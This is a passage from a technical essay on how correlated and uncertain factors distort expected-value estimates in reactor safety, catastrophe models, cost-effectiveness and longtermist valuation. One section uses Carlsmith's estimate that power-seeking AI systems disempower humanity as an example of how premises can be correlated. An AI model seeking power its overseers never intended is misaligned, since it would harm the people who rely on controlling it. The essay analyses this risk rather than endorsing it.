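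Ignoring the correlation can also remove accidents from the model. A reactor model may contain so many minimal cut sets that the software keeps only those above a cutoff, such as one in a billion per year. If it ranks them by the product of means, it may discard combinations of similar components whose true frequency is well above the cutoff. NRC gives the example of a plant with a calculated total risk of one in a million per year, where omitting cut sets with a true frequency of one in ten million would be significant. Safer designs are more exposed to this error because their total risk is closer to the cutoff.

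When similar components are in *different* cut sets, the dependence between their failure rates doesn't change the mean of the total, as with the two routes that shared a death toll. But treating the rates as independent understates the uncertainty in the total, because a high failure rate raises the probability of several cut sets at once.

### Events that cause one another and errors that go together

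Two pumps can also fail together from a common cause. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) lists fire, flooding, vibration, contamination and a shared manufacturing history as examples. This dependence is between events, so it would remain even if the engineers knew every probability exactly.

Common-cause failure can be a much larger problem than state-of-knowledge correlation. In Deng's figures, a common cause disables both pumps with a mean probability of 9.28 × 10⁻⁶, about 160 times the 5.81 × 10⁻⁸ for two separate failures. Correcting for state-of-knowledge correlation triples the probability of separate failures, but that is a tiny part of the total, so an analyst with limited time should look for common causes first.

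Conditional probabilities handle this kind of dependence exactly, as they do in Hellman's chain. Deng's common-cause figure implies that about one pump failure in 15 involves both pumps. The chance that the second pump fails *given that the first has* is therefore at least 1/15, or 6.7%, compared with a pump's overall failure chance of 0.0139%.

However, conditional probabilities are uncertain too, and an analyst's errors about several of them may be linked. In the invented example, the chance of escalation given a trigger is either 2% or 18%, with a mean of 10%. If the trigger and escalation factors are positively correlated, multiplying by 10% gives the wrong result, even though the chance of escalation is already conditional on a trigger.

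The reason is that a trigger would itself be evidence. In the earlier count of imagined years, 18 of the 20 triggers came in years with the high trigger chance, so 90% of triggers occur when both chances are high. Once a trigger has happened, the analyst's probability of escalation should be

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 18% = 16.4%.

Multiplying 1% by 16.4% gives the correct 0.164%. If all three factors move together, the death toll must also be conditional on a trigger and an escalation. After both, the probability that the factors are at their high values is about 98.8%, and the mean death toll is 1.78 billion instead of 1 billion. Expected deaths are then 1% × 16.4% × 1.78 billion, or 2.92 million a year.

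So three single numbers can give the exact expected value even when the factors are strongly dependent, but only if the analyst updates each one on everything earlier in the chain. When she imagines that a trigger has happened, she has to consider both how crises usually develop and what she would learn from the trigger about the world she is in.

### Six premises about AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the chance that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 through seeking power that people didn't intend them to have. His argument, which Bates later adapted for the survey, uses five conditional probabilities, each conditional on all the premises before it.

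| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
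| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

He warned that people may find it hard to update fully on the earlier premises, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. He tried to update and, for example, judged trillion-dollar damage much more likely once the second and third premises are true. As a partial check, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had adjusted his probabilities to be consistent across the versions, so the agreement is weak evidence that he had updated enough.

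An invented example shows how much this dependence could matter. Suppose the third, fourth and fifth premises all depend on how hard advanced AI is to control, and that it is equally likely to be easy or hard.

| Premise | If control is easy | If control is hard | Plain average | Average updated on earlier premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 10% | 70% | 40% | 40% |
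| Over $1 trillion of damage | 40% | 90% | 65% | 84% |
| Humanity disempowered | 10% | 70% | 40% | 66% |

The plain averages match Carlsmith's figures. Combined with his other three probabilities, they give a 5% chance of catastrophe, while the updated averages give 11%. If safe systems turn out to be much harder to build, the probability that control is hard rises from 50% to 87.5%, and if a trillion dollars of damage then occurs, it rises to 94%. Carlsmith was trying to give updated probabilities, so his 5% needs no correction if he succeeded. Someone who thought about each premise mostly in isolation would have estimated about half the actual risk.

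### Drawing the factors separately repeats the error

Simulation doesn't fix this unless the analyst specifies how the factors are related. If all three factors in the invented example move together but she draws each one independently, the average will approach 1 million deaths a year as she adds runs, not the correct 2.92 million. Collier and Reistle note that drawing their two components' failure probabilities independently gives the point estimate of 0.01. They got 0.026 in 20,000 runs only when each run used the same draw for both components.

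Carlsmith got about 1% when he entered low values for all of his premises and about 40% when he entered high values. When he sampled from distributions instead, the range narrowed somewhat, but he noted that this missed certain kinds of correlation. The errors in his premises are probably partly correlated, whereas the wide range would require them to be fully correlated.

A later interactive model of Carlsmith's argument, built in the modelling software Analytica, replaces each of the six probabilities with a distribution. The spread of each distribution is based on the differences between answers from reviewers of his report. The model draws the six probabilities independently, although its builders think the true covariances are probably not zero. Widening the distributions around Carlsmith's own estimates lowers the median result from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changes the mean.

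The product rule predicts the steady mean for independent factors. The mean falls very slightly because the builders hold each factor's median fixed instead of its mean. But neither result would hold if the six probabilities rose and fell together. All the factors would then reach their medians in the same run, so the median of the product would stay at 5% however wide the distributions were, while the mean would rise as they widened. If the logarithm of each probability's odds has a standard deviation of 1, a probability with a median of 40% falls between about 20% and 64% in two-thirds of the runs. The mean of the product is then about 4.8% when the factors are drawn separately and about 12% when they are fully linked.

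The builders' finding that extra uncertainty barely changes the mean risk therefore depends on the factors being independent. Their model can also multiply each reviewer's six answers together without mixing in answers from other reviewers. This preserves any tendency of a worried reviewer to give high answers throughout, but it can't show how one reviewer's errors about different premises are linked.

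### Drawing the factors together

When two components have the same failure probability, the NRC tells engineers to group their failures and use a single draw for the whole group in each run. The group can include human errors of a similar type, such as forgetting to return valves to their normal position after a test.

Most factors in a catastrophe model are related more loosely. For lognormal factors, an analyst can build in a partial correlation by giving them a shared ingredient:

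1. In each run, draw one number Z from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Draw another such number, ε, separately for each factor.
3. Set the logarithm of each factor to ln m + σ × (√r × Z + √(1 − r) × ε), where m is its median and σ is the standard deviation of its logarithm.
4. Multiply the factors, record the result and repeat.

The logarithms of any two factors then have a correlation of r. If r is 0, each factor depends only on its own draw, and if r is 1, they all depend only on Z.

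Even this simulation is unnecessary for calculating the mean, because the logarithm of the product follows a bell curve. The correlation multiplies the product of the means by e^(rσ²) for each pair of equally wide factors. The table gives the result for factors whose 95th percentile is 100 times their 5th.

| Correlation between the logarithms (r) | Two factors: mean as a multiple of the product of means | Three factors |
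|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 19 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 357 |

With three factors this wide, a moderate correlation affects the expected value more than most of the analyst's other choices. Ignoring a correlation of 0.5 would understate the expected value by a factor of about 19, the same error as entering medians instead of means for three independent factors.

Choosing the correlation is difficult. No one has a record of nuclear wars from which to calculate it, and changing it from 0.25 to 0.5 alters the three-factor result more than fourfold. Ferson and colleagues add that a correlation coefficient generally gives rather little information about *how* two quantities are related. Two factors might be linked mainly in the worst cases, or about equally everywhere, and have the same coefficient. This difference doesn't affect the mean of a product of two factors, which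 depends only on their means and covariance, but it can affect the mean of a product of three or more, and the chance of an extreme result.

### Splitting the calculation by a shared cause

It is often easier to say *why* two factors are related than to choose a number for the correlation. An analyst who suspects that reckless leadership would raise both the chance of a crisis and the chance that it escalates can build the calculation around that cause:

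1. List the possible states of the shared cause, and give each a probability.
2. Estimate the mean of every factor separately for each state.
3. Multiply the means within each state.
4. Average the results, weighted by the probabilities from step 1.

As a formula, with s for the state of the shared cause,

E[XY] = Σₛ P(s) × E[X | s] × E[Y | s].

This is exact as long as the factors are independent once the state is fixed.

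Suppose that leaders in the invented example are equally likely to be reckless or careful. Each of the first two factors has an 80% chance of being at its high value if the leaders are reckless and a 20% chance if they are careful. The death toll has a mean of 1 billion and is independent of both the leaders' type and the first two factors.

| Leaders | Mean chance of a trigger | Mean chance of escalation | Expected deaths per year |
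|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 1.48% | 14.8% | 2,190,400 |
| Careful | 0.52% | 5.2% | 270,400 |
| Average of the two | 1% | 10% | 1,230,400 |

The true mean is 23% above the product of the overall means. The analyst found this with two short multiplications, without running a simulation or specifying a correlation (her figures imply one of 0.36). She also found that 89% of the expected deaths come from the reckless case, and that she would reject the treaty if she knew the leaders were careful.

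The analyst should define the states by something that could plausibly drive the factors, such as the type of leadership or the difficulty of controlling AI. "Optimistic" and "pessimistic" states, in which every factor is favorable or unfavorable by definition, would assume that all the factors move together. She should also use the probabilities the states had before anything happened. If she gave the reckless case extra weight because a trigger is more likely there, she would count the same evidence twice, since the high trigger chance is already in the table.

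The method gets harder with several shared causes. Three causes with two states each make eight scenarios, and ten make 1,024. With that many, it is easier to run a simulation that first draws the state of every cause and then draws the factors given those states. The simulation in Murray and colleagues' cyberattack models has this structure, with the choice of expert as the shared cause.

### When the dependence is unknown

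Sometimes the analyst can't describe how the factors depend on one another. Ferson and colleagues call it a myth that analysts may then ignore the dependence, and suggest calculating the lowest and highest results that any dependence could produce.

The probability that two events both happen is at most the smaller of their two probabilities, and at least zero or the sum of the two probabilities minus 1, whichever is greater. When two events have chances of 29% and 22%, the chance of both is 6.4% if they are independent, but without that assumption it can be anywhere from 0% to 22%. For Deng's two pumps, the highest possible probability that both fail is 1.39 × 10⁻⁴, more than 7,000 times the product of the means. This range is too wide to reveal much about the pumps, but it shows how much their calculated safety depends on the assumption that they fail independently.

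Gray, Ferson and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution-free risk analysis*, give a similar rule for the mean of a product. A correlation always lies between −1 and 1, so the covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations in either direction. The mean of XY therefore lies in the range

E[X] × E[Y] ± √(Var(X) × Var(Y)).

For the invented trigger and escalation, this is 0.1% ± 0.064%. If the death toll is independent of both, the expected number of deaths is between 360,000 and 1.64 million a year. If the analyst doesn't know how the death toll is related to them either, the upper limit rises to 2.92 million and the lower limit stays at 360,000.

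Partial knowledge narrows the range. If she is confident that the correlation between trigger and escalation is positive but no greater than 0.5, and that the death toll is independent of both, the expected number of deaths is at least the product of the means, 1 million, and at most 1.32 million.

For very uncertain factors, the rule can give limits too wide to be useful. Two lognormal factors whose 95th percentile is 100 times their 5th each have a standard deviation about 2.5 times the mean. The rule then puts the lower limit for the mean of their product far below zero, although a product of positive numbers can't have a negative mean. An analyst who knows the two distributions can find tighter limits by pairing their values. The mean of the product is largest when the highest value of one factor is paired with the highest of the other, the second highest with the second highest, and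 so on, and smallest when one factor's order is reversed. For these two factors, the mean of the product must be between 0.14 and 7.1 times the product of the means.

The range widens again if the analyst knows only each quantity's mean and its lowest and highest possible values, a case that Ferson, Ginzburg and colleagues consider in *Absolute Bounds on the Mean of Sum, Product, etc*. Suppose the yearly chance of a trigger is between 0% and 10%, with a mean of 1%, and the chance of escalation is between 0% and 100%, with a mean of 10%. The mean chance of both could be zero, if escalation is possible only in the cases where a trigger isn't. It could also be 1%, ten times the product of the means, if there is a 10% chance that both factors are at their maximum and a 90% chance that both are zero.

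Even a wide range can be enough for a decision. If all three factors in the invented example might be related in any way, the analyst should sign a treaty that results in 300,000 deaths and reject one that results in 3 million, without learning more about the dependence. For the treaty that results in 500,000 deaths, the range isn't enough, and she has to work out whether the chances of a trigger and of escalation are more likely to rise together or to offset each other.

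## When the result wanted is not a plain product

Putting the true means of independent factors into a formula is guaranteed to give the right expected value only if the formula is a product or a sum of products. Many questions about catastrophic risk need other operations. People ask how likely a catastrophe is within a century, how long it will be until one happens, how many lives a dollar saves, or how much a safer decade adds to the future. For these questions, putting means into the formula generally gives a different answer from averaging the formula's results, as it did for the chance of an empty galaxy.

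### Jensen's inequality

A function is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and *concave* if the line never passes above it. Jensen's inequality states that for any convex function g and uncertain quantity X,

g(E[X]) ≤ E[g(X)].

If X has two equally likely values, the average of g at those values is the height of the midpoint of the straight line joining the two points on the graph of g. The point estimate, g(E[X]), is the height of the curve at the same place. A convex curve sags below the line, so the point estimate is too low. For a concave function, the curve is above the line and the point estimate is too high.

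Deng notes that the two sides are equal only if X is constant or g is linear. Multiplication is safe because a product is linear in each factor when the others stay fixed.

For a smooth function and a factor that stays fairly close to its mean μ,

E[g(X)] ≈ g(μ) + ½ × g″(μ) × Var(X),

where g″(μ), the second derivative, measures how quickly the slope of the curve is changing at the mean. The error in the point estimate is therefore small if the curve is nearly straight or the factor is nearly certain. For g(x) = x² the formula is exact, and it gives the extra variance term that appeared when two components shared one uncertain failure rate.

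| Result wanted | Shape, as a function of the yearly risk | Result of entering the mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one catastrophe in several years | concave | too high |
| Chance of getting through those years | convex | too low |
| Expected wait until the catastrophe | convex | too low |

### Risk over many years

If a catastrophe has a chance p of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is

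1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the invented example, if the trigger and escalation factors are independent, the yearly chance of an escalation is 0.004%, 0.036% or 0.324%. The middle value is twice as likely as either of the others, and the mean is 0.1%.

| Period | Chance of escalation, using the mean of 0.1% | Average over the possible yearly risks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.00% | 0.99% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 8.8% |
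| 1,000 years | 63% | 40% |
| 10,000 years | 99.995% | 82% |

Over 1,000 years, the highest yearly risk gives a 96% chance of escalation and the lowest gives 4%. The highest yearly risk is 81 times the lowest, but its cumulative chance can't go above 100%, so it offsets the low values less than it does in the single-year average.

Survival is also evidence about the level of risk. A lifetime is *exponential* if its risk of ending is constant. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) cites a proof that when a population mixes exponential lifetimes with different risks, its overall mortality rate falls with time. The members with the highest risk tend to die first, leaving a safer group. The same mathematics applies to one world with an unknown risk. If 1,000 years pass without an escalation, the analyst should lower her estimate of the yearly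 risk from 0.1% to 0.028%, because a world with the highest risk would probably not have lasted that long. The calculation that uses the mean keeps the risk at 0.1% in every year.

In a more extreme case, the risk of extinction per century is constant but could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. Using the mean of 50% for every century gives a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten centuries, but the correct chance is 1 in 11. After one century of survival, the risk for the next century falls to a third, and after two it falls to a quarter.

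These results assume that the unknown risk is the same every year. If a new risk were drawn independently each year from the same distribution, the yearly survival chances would be independent factors, so the calculation with the mean would be exact. Real risks probably fall between these two cases, because some causes, such as the design of an early-warning system, last for decades and others change with each government.

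While the expected number of events n × μ is small, the point estimate is too high by a fraction of about

½ × n × μ × c²,

where c is again the standard deviation divided by the mean. This explains why the error was so small for Deng's emergency equipment. Over 24 hours, the motor-driven pump has an expected 0.00014 failures and its c² is 2, so the point estimate is too high by about 0.014% of its value. For the diesel generator, the figures are 0.019 and 0.5, and the error is about 0.5%.

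Deng treats the formula as practically linear when the failure rate times the number of hours is below about 0.01. The product has to be that small for all plausible failure rates, not just the mean. If the expected number of events is lognormally distributed with a mean of 0.01 and a 95th percentile 1,000 times its 5th, the point estimate is about 15% too high. Analysts may be that uncertain about the rate of a catastrophe, though engineers rarely are about the failure rate of a pump.

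Collier and Reistle tested how the error changes with mission length, using 100,000 random values of a failure rate whose standard deviation equals its mean. The point estimate and the simulated mean agree for a mission of 100 hours but differ for one of 1.5 million hours. For still longer missions both approach 100%, but they don't agree again until even the lowest plausible rate has had time to cause a failure. In the invented example, the chance of getting through 10,000 years without an escalation is 18%, whereas using only the mean rate gives 0.0045%.

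### The expected wait

If the yearly risk p is constant, the average wait until the catastrophe is 1/p years. The mean risk of 0.1% gives a wait of 1,000 years. The three possible risks give waits of 25,000, about 2,778 and about 309 years, which average 7,716 years when the middle one is counted twice.

The lowest risk accounts for 81% of that average, although it has only a 25% chance of being true. The median wait is about 1,750 years, so a planner who took 7,716 years as the time available would be badly misled. If there were any chance that the yearly risk was exactly zero, the expected wait would be infinite.

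Dividing by an uncertain quantity always causes this problem. If X and Y are independent and Y is positive,

E[X/Y] = E[X] × E[1/Y],

and because 1/Y is convex, the mean of 1/Y is at least 1 divided by the mean of Y. For a lognormal Y, it is e^(σ²) times as large. That is 1.6 times for a quantity whose 95th percentile is 10 times its 5th, 7.1 times if the ratio is 100, and 82 times if it is 1,000.

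Collier and Reistle divide one lognormal quantity, X, by another, Y, each with a mean of 0.10 and an error factor of 5. Dividing the means gives 1, but the mean of X/Y is 2.6. Because the two distributions are identical, the mean of Y/X is also 2.6. Each quantity is therefore 2.6 times the other on average, so neither mean ratio can be used to determine which is larger.

The two engineers add that the mean of a quotient is always greater than the quotient of the means. This is true when the numerator and denominator are independent and the denominator is positive and uncertain, but not in general. If the numerator always equals the denominator, for instance, both calculations give 1.

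### Dollars per life and lives per dollar

Quotients come up most often in estimates of cost-effectiveness. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, a forum post about simulation software, gives the example of a program that costs $10,000 and is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. The average is 100 lives, or $100 per life. But software that calculates the cost per life in each run gets $10,000, $100 or about $50, and reports a mean of about $3,400.

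A donor who funded hundreds of programs like this would pay about $100 per life, so the simulation's $3,400 is a correct mean but the wrong figure to use. One reader suggested that $3,400 would be right if the program always saved the same unknown number of lives, because repeating it would never average out the bad case. The mean cost per life would stay at $3,400, but the program would still save 100 lives in expectation for every $10,000, which is what matters to a donor trying to save as many people as possible.

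The post cites three published analyses in which the choice of average mattered. This choice changed a result by a factor of ten in an analysis of spending on criminal justice reform, and changed the results by less than a factor of two in the other analyses.

The choice is harder when the cost is uncertain. Suppose a program saves one life for $10, $1,000 or $10,000, with equal probability. The mean cost divided by the mean effect is $3,670 per life. If we instead calculate lives per dollar for each cost, we get 0.1, 0.001 and 0.0001, with a mean of 0.0337, or $29.67 per life.

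The right figure depends on what the funder has promised. With a fixed budget B, and a program that can use any amount of money equally well,

expected lives saved = B × E[effect ÷ cost].

This funder needs the mean of the ratio with cost in the denominator, so should use $29.67. A funder who promises to pay for one life in each of many separate projects, whatever each costs, will spend $3,670 per life on average. The post's author first argued for dividing the mean cost by the mean effect, but changed position after readers objected, because donors nearly always give a fixed amount.

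The author's later example compares the two promises by spending $6,000 on each. Saving a life costs $10, $1,000 or $1,990. If the donor gives the money to one program that can be repeated at its unknown cost, it saves 600, 6 or about 3 lives, an average of 203, or about $30 per life. If the money instead pays for two projects at each price, each saving one person, it saves six lives at an average of $1,000 each.

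The low figure depends almost entirely on the cheap case, which assumes there are 600 people to save at $10 each. If the program could reach only 100 people, the average would fall to about 36 lives, or $165 each. The assumption that a program can grow without limit therefore deserves as much attention as the distribution of its cost. If the cost could be almost zero, the mean of effect divided by cost could become enormous just because the formula has no cap on the number of lives a donor can buy.

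Health economists have argued about the same two averages. Stinnett and Paltiel (1997), in *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, compare the "mean ratio" of cost to effect with the "ratio of means". They conclude that the ratio of means follows from the theory behind cost-effectiveness analysis. This is consistent with the advice to a donor with a fixed budget, because a health service that adopts a treatment usually pays for every eligible patient, whatever the final cost. If the service will pay £20,000 for an extra year of healthy life, it should adopt the treatment when

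£20,000 × E[effect] − E[cost] > 0.

This difference is the expected *net benefit*. It is linear in the effect and the cost, so their means are enough to calculate it. If E[effect] is positive, dividing by it turns the condition into a limit of £20,000 on the ratio of means.

### How much the difference matters in health models

The effect and the cost may themselves come from a nonlinear model. Thom (2022), in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Analysis of a Simple Markov Model*, tests how much this nonlinearity can change a decision. A *Markov model* divides patients among states such as healthy and dead, and moves some of them between states in each period. It multiplies survival chances over many periods, so an uncertain death rate affects its result much as an uncertain yearly risk affects the result of the formula for n years.

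NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments, assessed the drug rivaroxaban for artery disease. The model's point estimate was £16,602 per extra QALY (a year of life in full health), while simulation gave £8,138. NICE and its Canadian counterpart both recommend simulation for the main analysis.

To see how common such differences are, Thom compared two treatments in a model with three states, ten six-month periods and 10,000 sets of assumptions. One treatment reduced deaths but cost more and had more side effects. When neither treatment was both cheaper and more effective in the simulation, the two methods disagreed about which was better value in about 2% or 7% of cases, depending on which treatment was better value in the simulation. In one case, the point estimate was £23,536 per QALY, above the £20,000 limit, while the simulation gave £19,661.

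The average net benefit was almost the same, at £6,022 from the point estimates and £6,029 from the simulations. In 95% of cases, the two differed by less than about £265. The differences fall about equally on both sides of zero, and each simulation used only 1,000 draws, so part of the disagreement may be random error. Thom recommends against basing decisions on point estimates in any nonlinear model. The results support a narrower rule of simulating when the point estimate is close to the decision limit, and comparing net benefits, which Thom found more stable than ratios.

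### The value of the future

The benefit of preventing extinction depends on how long humanity would otherwise last, which in turn depends on the risks that remain. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for Rethink Priorities, extends a model by Toby Ord, David Thorstad and Tom Adamczewski. In year t, humanity becomes extinct with probability rₜ. If it survives, that year adds an amount of value vₜ. The expected value of the future is then

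E(w) = Σₜ (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₜ) × vₜ,

where the sum runs over all years until some final year, or forever. Each year counts in proportion to the chance of reaching it. A measure M that lowers some of the risks changes the future from w to w′, and its value is

E(M) = E(w′) − E(w).

If the risk r and the yearly value v never change and there is no final year, E(w) is v × (1 − r)/r. Using the mean of an uncertain r would understate the value of the future, for the same reason that it understated the expected wait.

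But the value of a brief reduction in risk behaves differently. Suppose a measure removes a fraction f of the first year's risk. This multiplies the chance of reaching every later year by 1 + f × r/(1 − r), so

E(M) = f × r/(1 − r) × v × (1 − r)/r = f × v.

The risk r cancels out, so halving it for one year is worth half a year of value whether it is 1% or 0.01%. When the risk is higher, the measure reduces the chance of extinction by more, but humanity has less time left to enjoy the benefit. Someone who is unsure of r can therefore use any point estimate and get the right answer.

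This result no longer holds if later years are worth more than earlier ones. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19%, with a mean of 0.1%. The table shows how much larger the true expected values are than those calculated from the mean risk.

| Value of year t | Value of the whole future, for small r | Whole future: true mean ÷ point estimate | One-year cut in risk: true mean ÷ point estimate |
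|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | about 1/r | 5.3 | 1 |
| Proportional to t | about 1/r² | 50 | 5.3 |
| Proportional to t² | about 2/r³ | 500 | 50 |
| Proportional to t³ | about 6/r⁴ | 5,000 | 500 |

Muñoz Morán uses slower growth in the main results, with value rising by the century instead of by the year. This lowers the ratios in the table by less than 10%. Cubic growth is a common assumption for a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions. The faster the growth, the more the expected value depends on the possibility that the risk is very low.

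The choice of final year can matter as much as the uncertainty. In the report's worked case, the risk of extinction is 0.2229% a year for a century, or one in five over the whole century, and then drops to 0.01% a year. Every year has the same value, and the world ends after 10,000 years at the latest. Halving the risk for the first five years raises the expected value of the future from 5,116.5 to 5,145.2 years, a gain of about 28.6.

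If the later risk of 0.01% is instead uncertain, and equally likely to be 0.001% or 0.019%, the gain rises only to about 31.6 years, because the 10,000-year limit prevents the lower risk from adding much. Without the limit, the gain would be about 45 years with the mean risk and 236 with the two possible risks. The choice of final year therefore matters more here than the distribution of the risk, and an analyst has more reason to choose it carefully.

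Muñoz Morán proves that, for every pattern of growth in the report, the value of the future is finite as long as the risk settles at some level above zero. However, averaging over uncertainty about that level can make the expected value infinite. If a constant yearly risk r is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 0.2%, it is certain to be above zero, and the point estimate, which uses the mean risk of 0.1%, is 999 years of constant value. But the average of (1 − r)/r, the value at each level of risk, is infinite because values of r close to zero contribute too much. To get a finite answer, the analyst has to rule out risks arbitrarily close to zero or impose a final year.

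Muñoz Morán lists simulation with uncertain inputs as future work and gives separate results for twenty combinations of risk and growth. A measure that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years is worth about 0.0005 years of the world's present value if risk and value are constant, but about 54,600 years if humanity is passing through a short dangerous period and value then grows cubically. An analyst who gives the second scenario a 1% chance gets an expected value of at least 546 years, about a million times the result for the first.

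A scenario in the middle of the range can't replace this average, but the average depends heavily on the 1% and on the analyst's ability to tell 1% from 0.01%. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney finds a similar pattern in a model of attempts to influence the far future. The case for such attempts mostly survives, but much of their expected value seems to come from very small probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Neither multiplication nor simulation can determine whether people should act on probabilities that small, because that is a question about how to make decisions.

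### Combining an estimate with earlier beliefs

The spread of an estimate affects how far it should move the analyst's mean, as with the noisy study earlier. Holden Karnofsky based his argument on this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objects to ranking charities by rough estimates of expected value without considering how reliable each estimate is.

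His everyday example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. A beer-rating site solved the same problem by treating each beer as though it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. With that formula, three perfect reviews give a score of

(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 ≈ 3.97,

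while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70. The ten extra reviews act as a *prior*, a statement of what someone believed before seeing the evidence. The site never explained why it chose ten. Karnofsky recalls that it once used a larger number and that its rankings changed dramatically when it switched.

For estimates without a number of reviews, he uses the bell-curve formula from the example of the noisy study, which weights each mean by the inverse of its variance. Suppose that a typical program has a value of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. One program then gets an estimate of 4, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5, and another gets an estimate of 10, with an error of 3. The inverse variances are 1 for the prior, 4 for the first estimate and 1/9 for the second, so the revised means are

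(1 × 0 + 4 × 4) ÷ (1 + 4) = 3.2

and

(1 × 0 + 1/9 × 10) ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 1.0.

The program with the lower estimate is now the better choice. Simulation alone wouldn't have shown this, because draws from a bell curve centered on 10 average 10 no matter how wide the curve is.

Vasco Grilo replies that this is a reason to weight the prior properly, not to give up on a final point estimate. The revised means of 3.2 and 1.0 are single numbers, so someone who wants to maximize expected value can rank the programs by them. The same method can combine several studies, weighting each in proportion to the inverse of its variance.

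Grilo's reply answers the mathematical point, but Karnofsky also doubts that people can make the adjustment explicitly. Nobody knows how much good a dollar does on average, or even whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, all health charities or charities in general. He therefore prefers to make part of the adjustment intuitively, and says he trusts his intuitions more than the formal model. But an intuitive adjustment also uses a prior, and other people can't check that prior unless he writes it down.

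The formula has a striking consequence for extravagant claims. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused. Even a tiny chance that the threat is real seems to justify paying. Karnofsky supposes that the claimed value is X and that the standard deviation of its error is also X. With the same prior as before, the revised mean is

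X ÷ (X² + 1).

This is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000, so beyond a certain point a bigger threat deserves less attention.

The result depends on the prior being a bell curve, as well as on the size of the error. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gives values above 10 a chance of less than one in 10²², so the prior had almost ruled out large values before the stranger made the claim. Someone who thought one action in a million might be worth a billion units would already have a prior mean of about 1,000, and would need evidence against the claim to dismiss it. The shape of the prior is therefore a central part of the disagreement in work on catastrophic risk, where a few actions might matter far more than the rest.

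### Evidence about the product

An analyst can adjust each factor separately if each piece of evidence concerns only one of them. Evidence about the product makes the factors dependent, even if they were independent before, so the analyst has to adjust them together.

Suppose an analyst learns that the yearly chance of escalation in the invented example is exactly 0.036%. Either the trigger chance is high and the chance that a trigger escalates is low, or the reverse. The two possibilities are equally likely, so the factors still have means of 1% and 10%, and the product of those means is still 0.1%, not the known 0.036%.

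A long period without a catastrophe is a weaker form of the same evidence. After 1,000 years with no escalation, the trigger factor has a mean of 0.69% and the escalation factor has a mean of 6.9%. Multiplying them gives 0.048% a year, 72% more than the correct 0.028%. The quiet years are the strongest evidence against both factors being high together, so the factors have a negative covariance. After only 100 quiet years, the product of the revised means is 0.088% a year, about 5% more than the correct 0.084%.

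To avoid the error, the analyst should update the probability of each *combination* of values, multiply the values within each combination, and then average the products. With two factors that have two values each, she can do this by hand. With more factors, she can run a simulation, as long as she weights each run by how well its values predict what has happened.

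## Sampling error and errors in the model itself

Two analysts who run the same simulation will get slightly different means, because the computer draws different random values each time. Each simulated mean estimates the mean that the model implies. If the model is a product of independent factors, multiplying their means gives that mean exactly. But both methods can give a precise but wrong answer if the model leaves something out, and that error is often far larger than the sampling error.

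### How many draws a mean needs

The *standard error* of a simulated mean is its typical distance from the model's true mean. For n independent draws, it is the standard deviation divided by √n. As a fraction of the mean, it is

c ÷ √n,

where c is again the standard deviation divided by the mean. Halving the error takes four times as many draws, and dividing it by ten takes a hundred times as many.

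Collier and Reistle show how sampling error shrinks as the number of samples grows, using a lognormal failure probability with a mean of 0.10 and an error factor of 5. The coefficient of variation, c, of this distribution is about 1.27, and the predictions in the last column use that value.

| Draws | Simulated mean | Actual error | Standard error from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1215 | 21.5% | 28% |
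| 100 | 0.0917 | 8.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.0970 | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.0986 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 20,000 | 0.0990 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Deng calculates how many draws a simulation needs to reach a given accuracy. For a lognormal quantity with an error factor of 10, it takes about 170,000 draws to get a 90% confidence interval whose full width is 2% of the mean. With an error factor of 3, it takes 16,500, whether the mean is one in 100,000 or one in a million, so a safer reactor doesn't need a longer simulation just because its risk is smaller. The Electric Power Research Institute recommends 25,000 draws, which gives an interval whose width is about 5% of the mean when the error factor is 10.

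Products need many more draws, because the values of 1 + c² for independent factors multiply together. With an error factor of 10, the 95th percentile is 100 times the 5th, and 1 + c² is about 7.1. The table shows the effect of multiplying several such factors.

| Number of factors | c for the product | Draws for a 10% standard error in the mean | Draws for a 10% standard error in the 95th percentile |
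|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 610 | 880 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 4,900 | 1,750 |
| 3 | 19 | 36,000 | 2,600 |
| 4 | 50 | 254,000 | 3,500 |
| 5 | 134 | 1.8 million | 4,400 |

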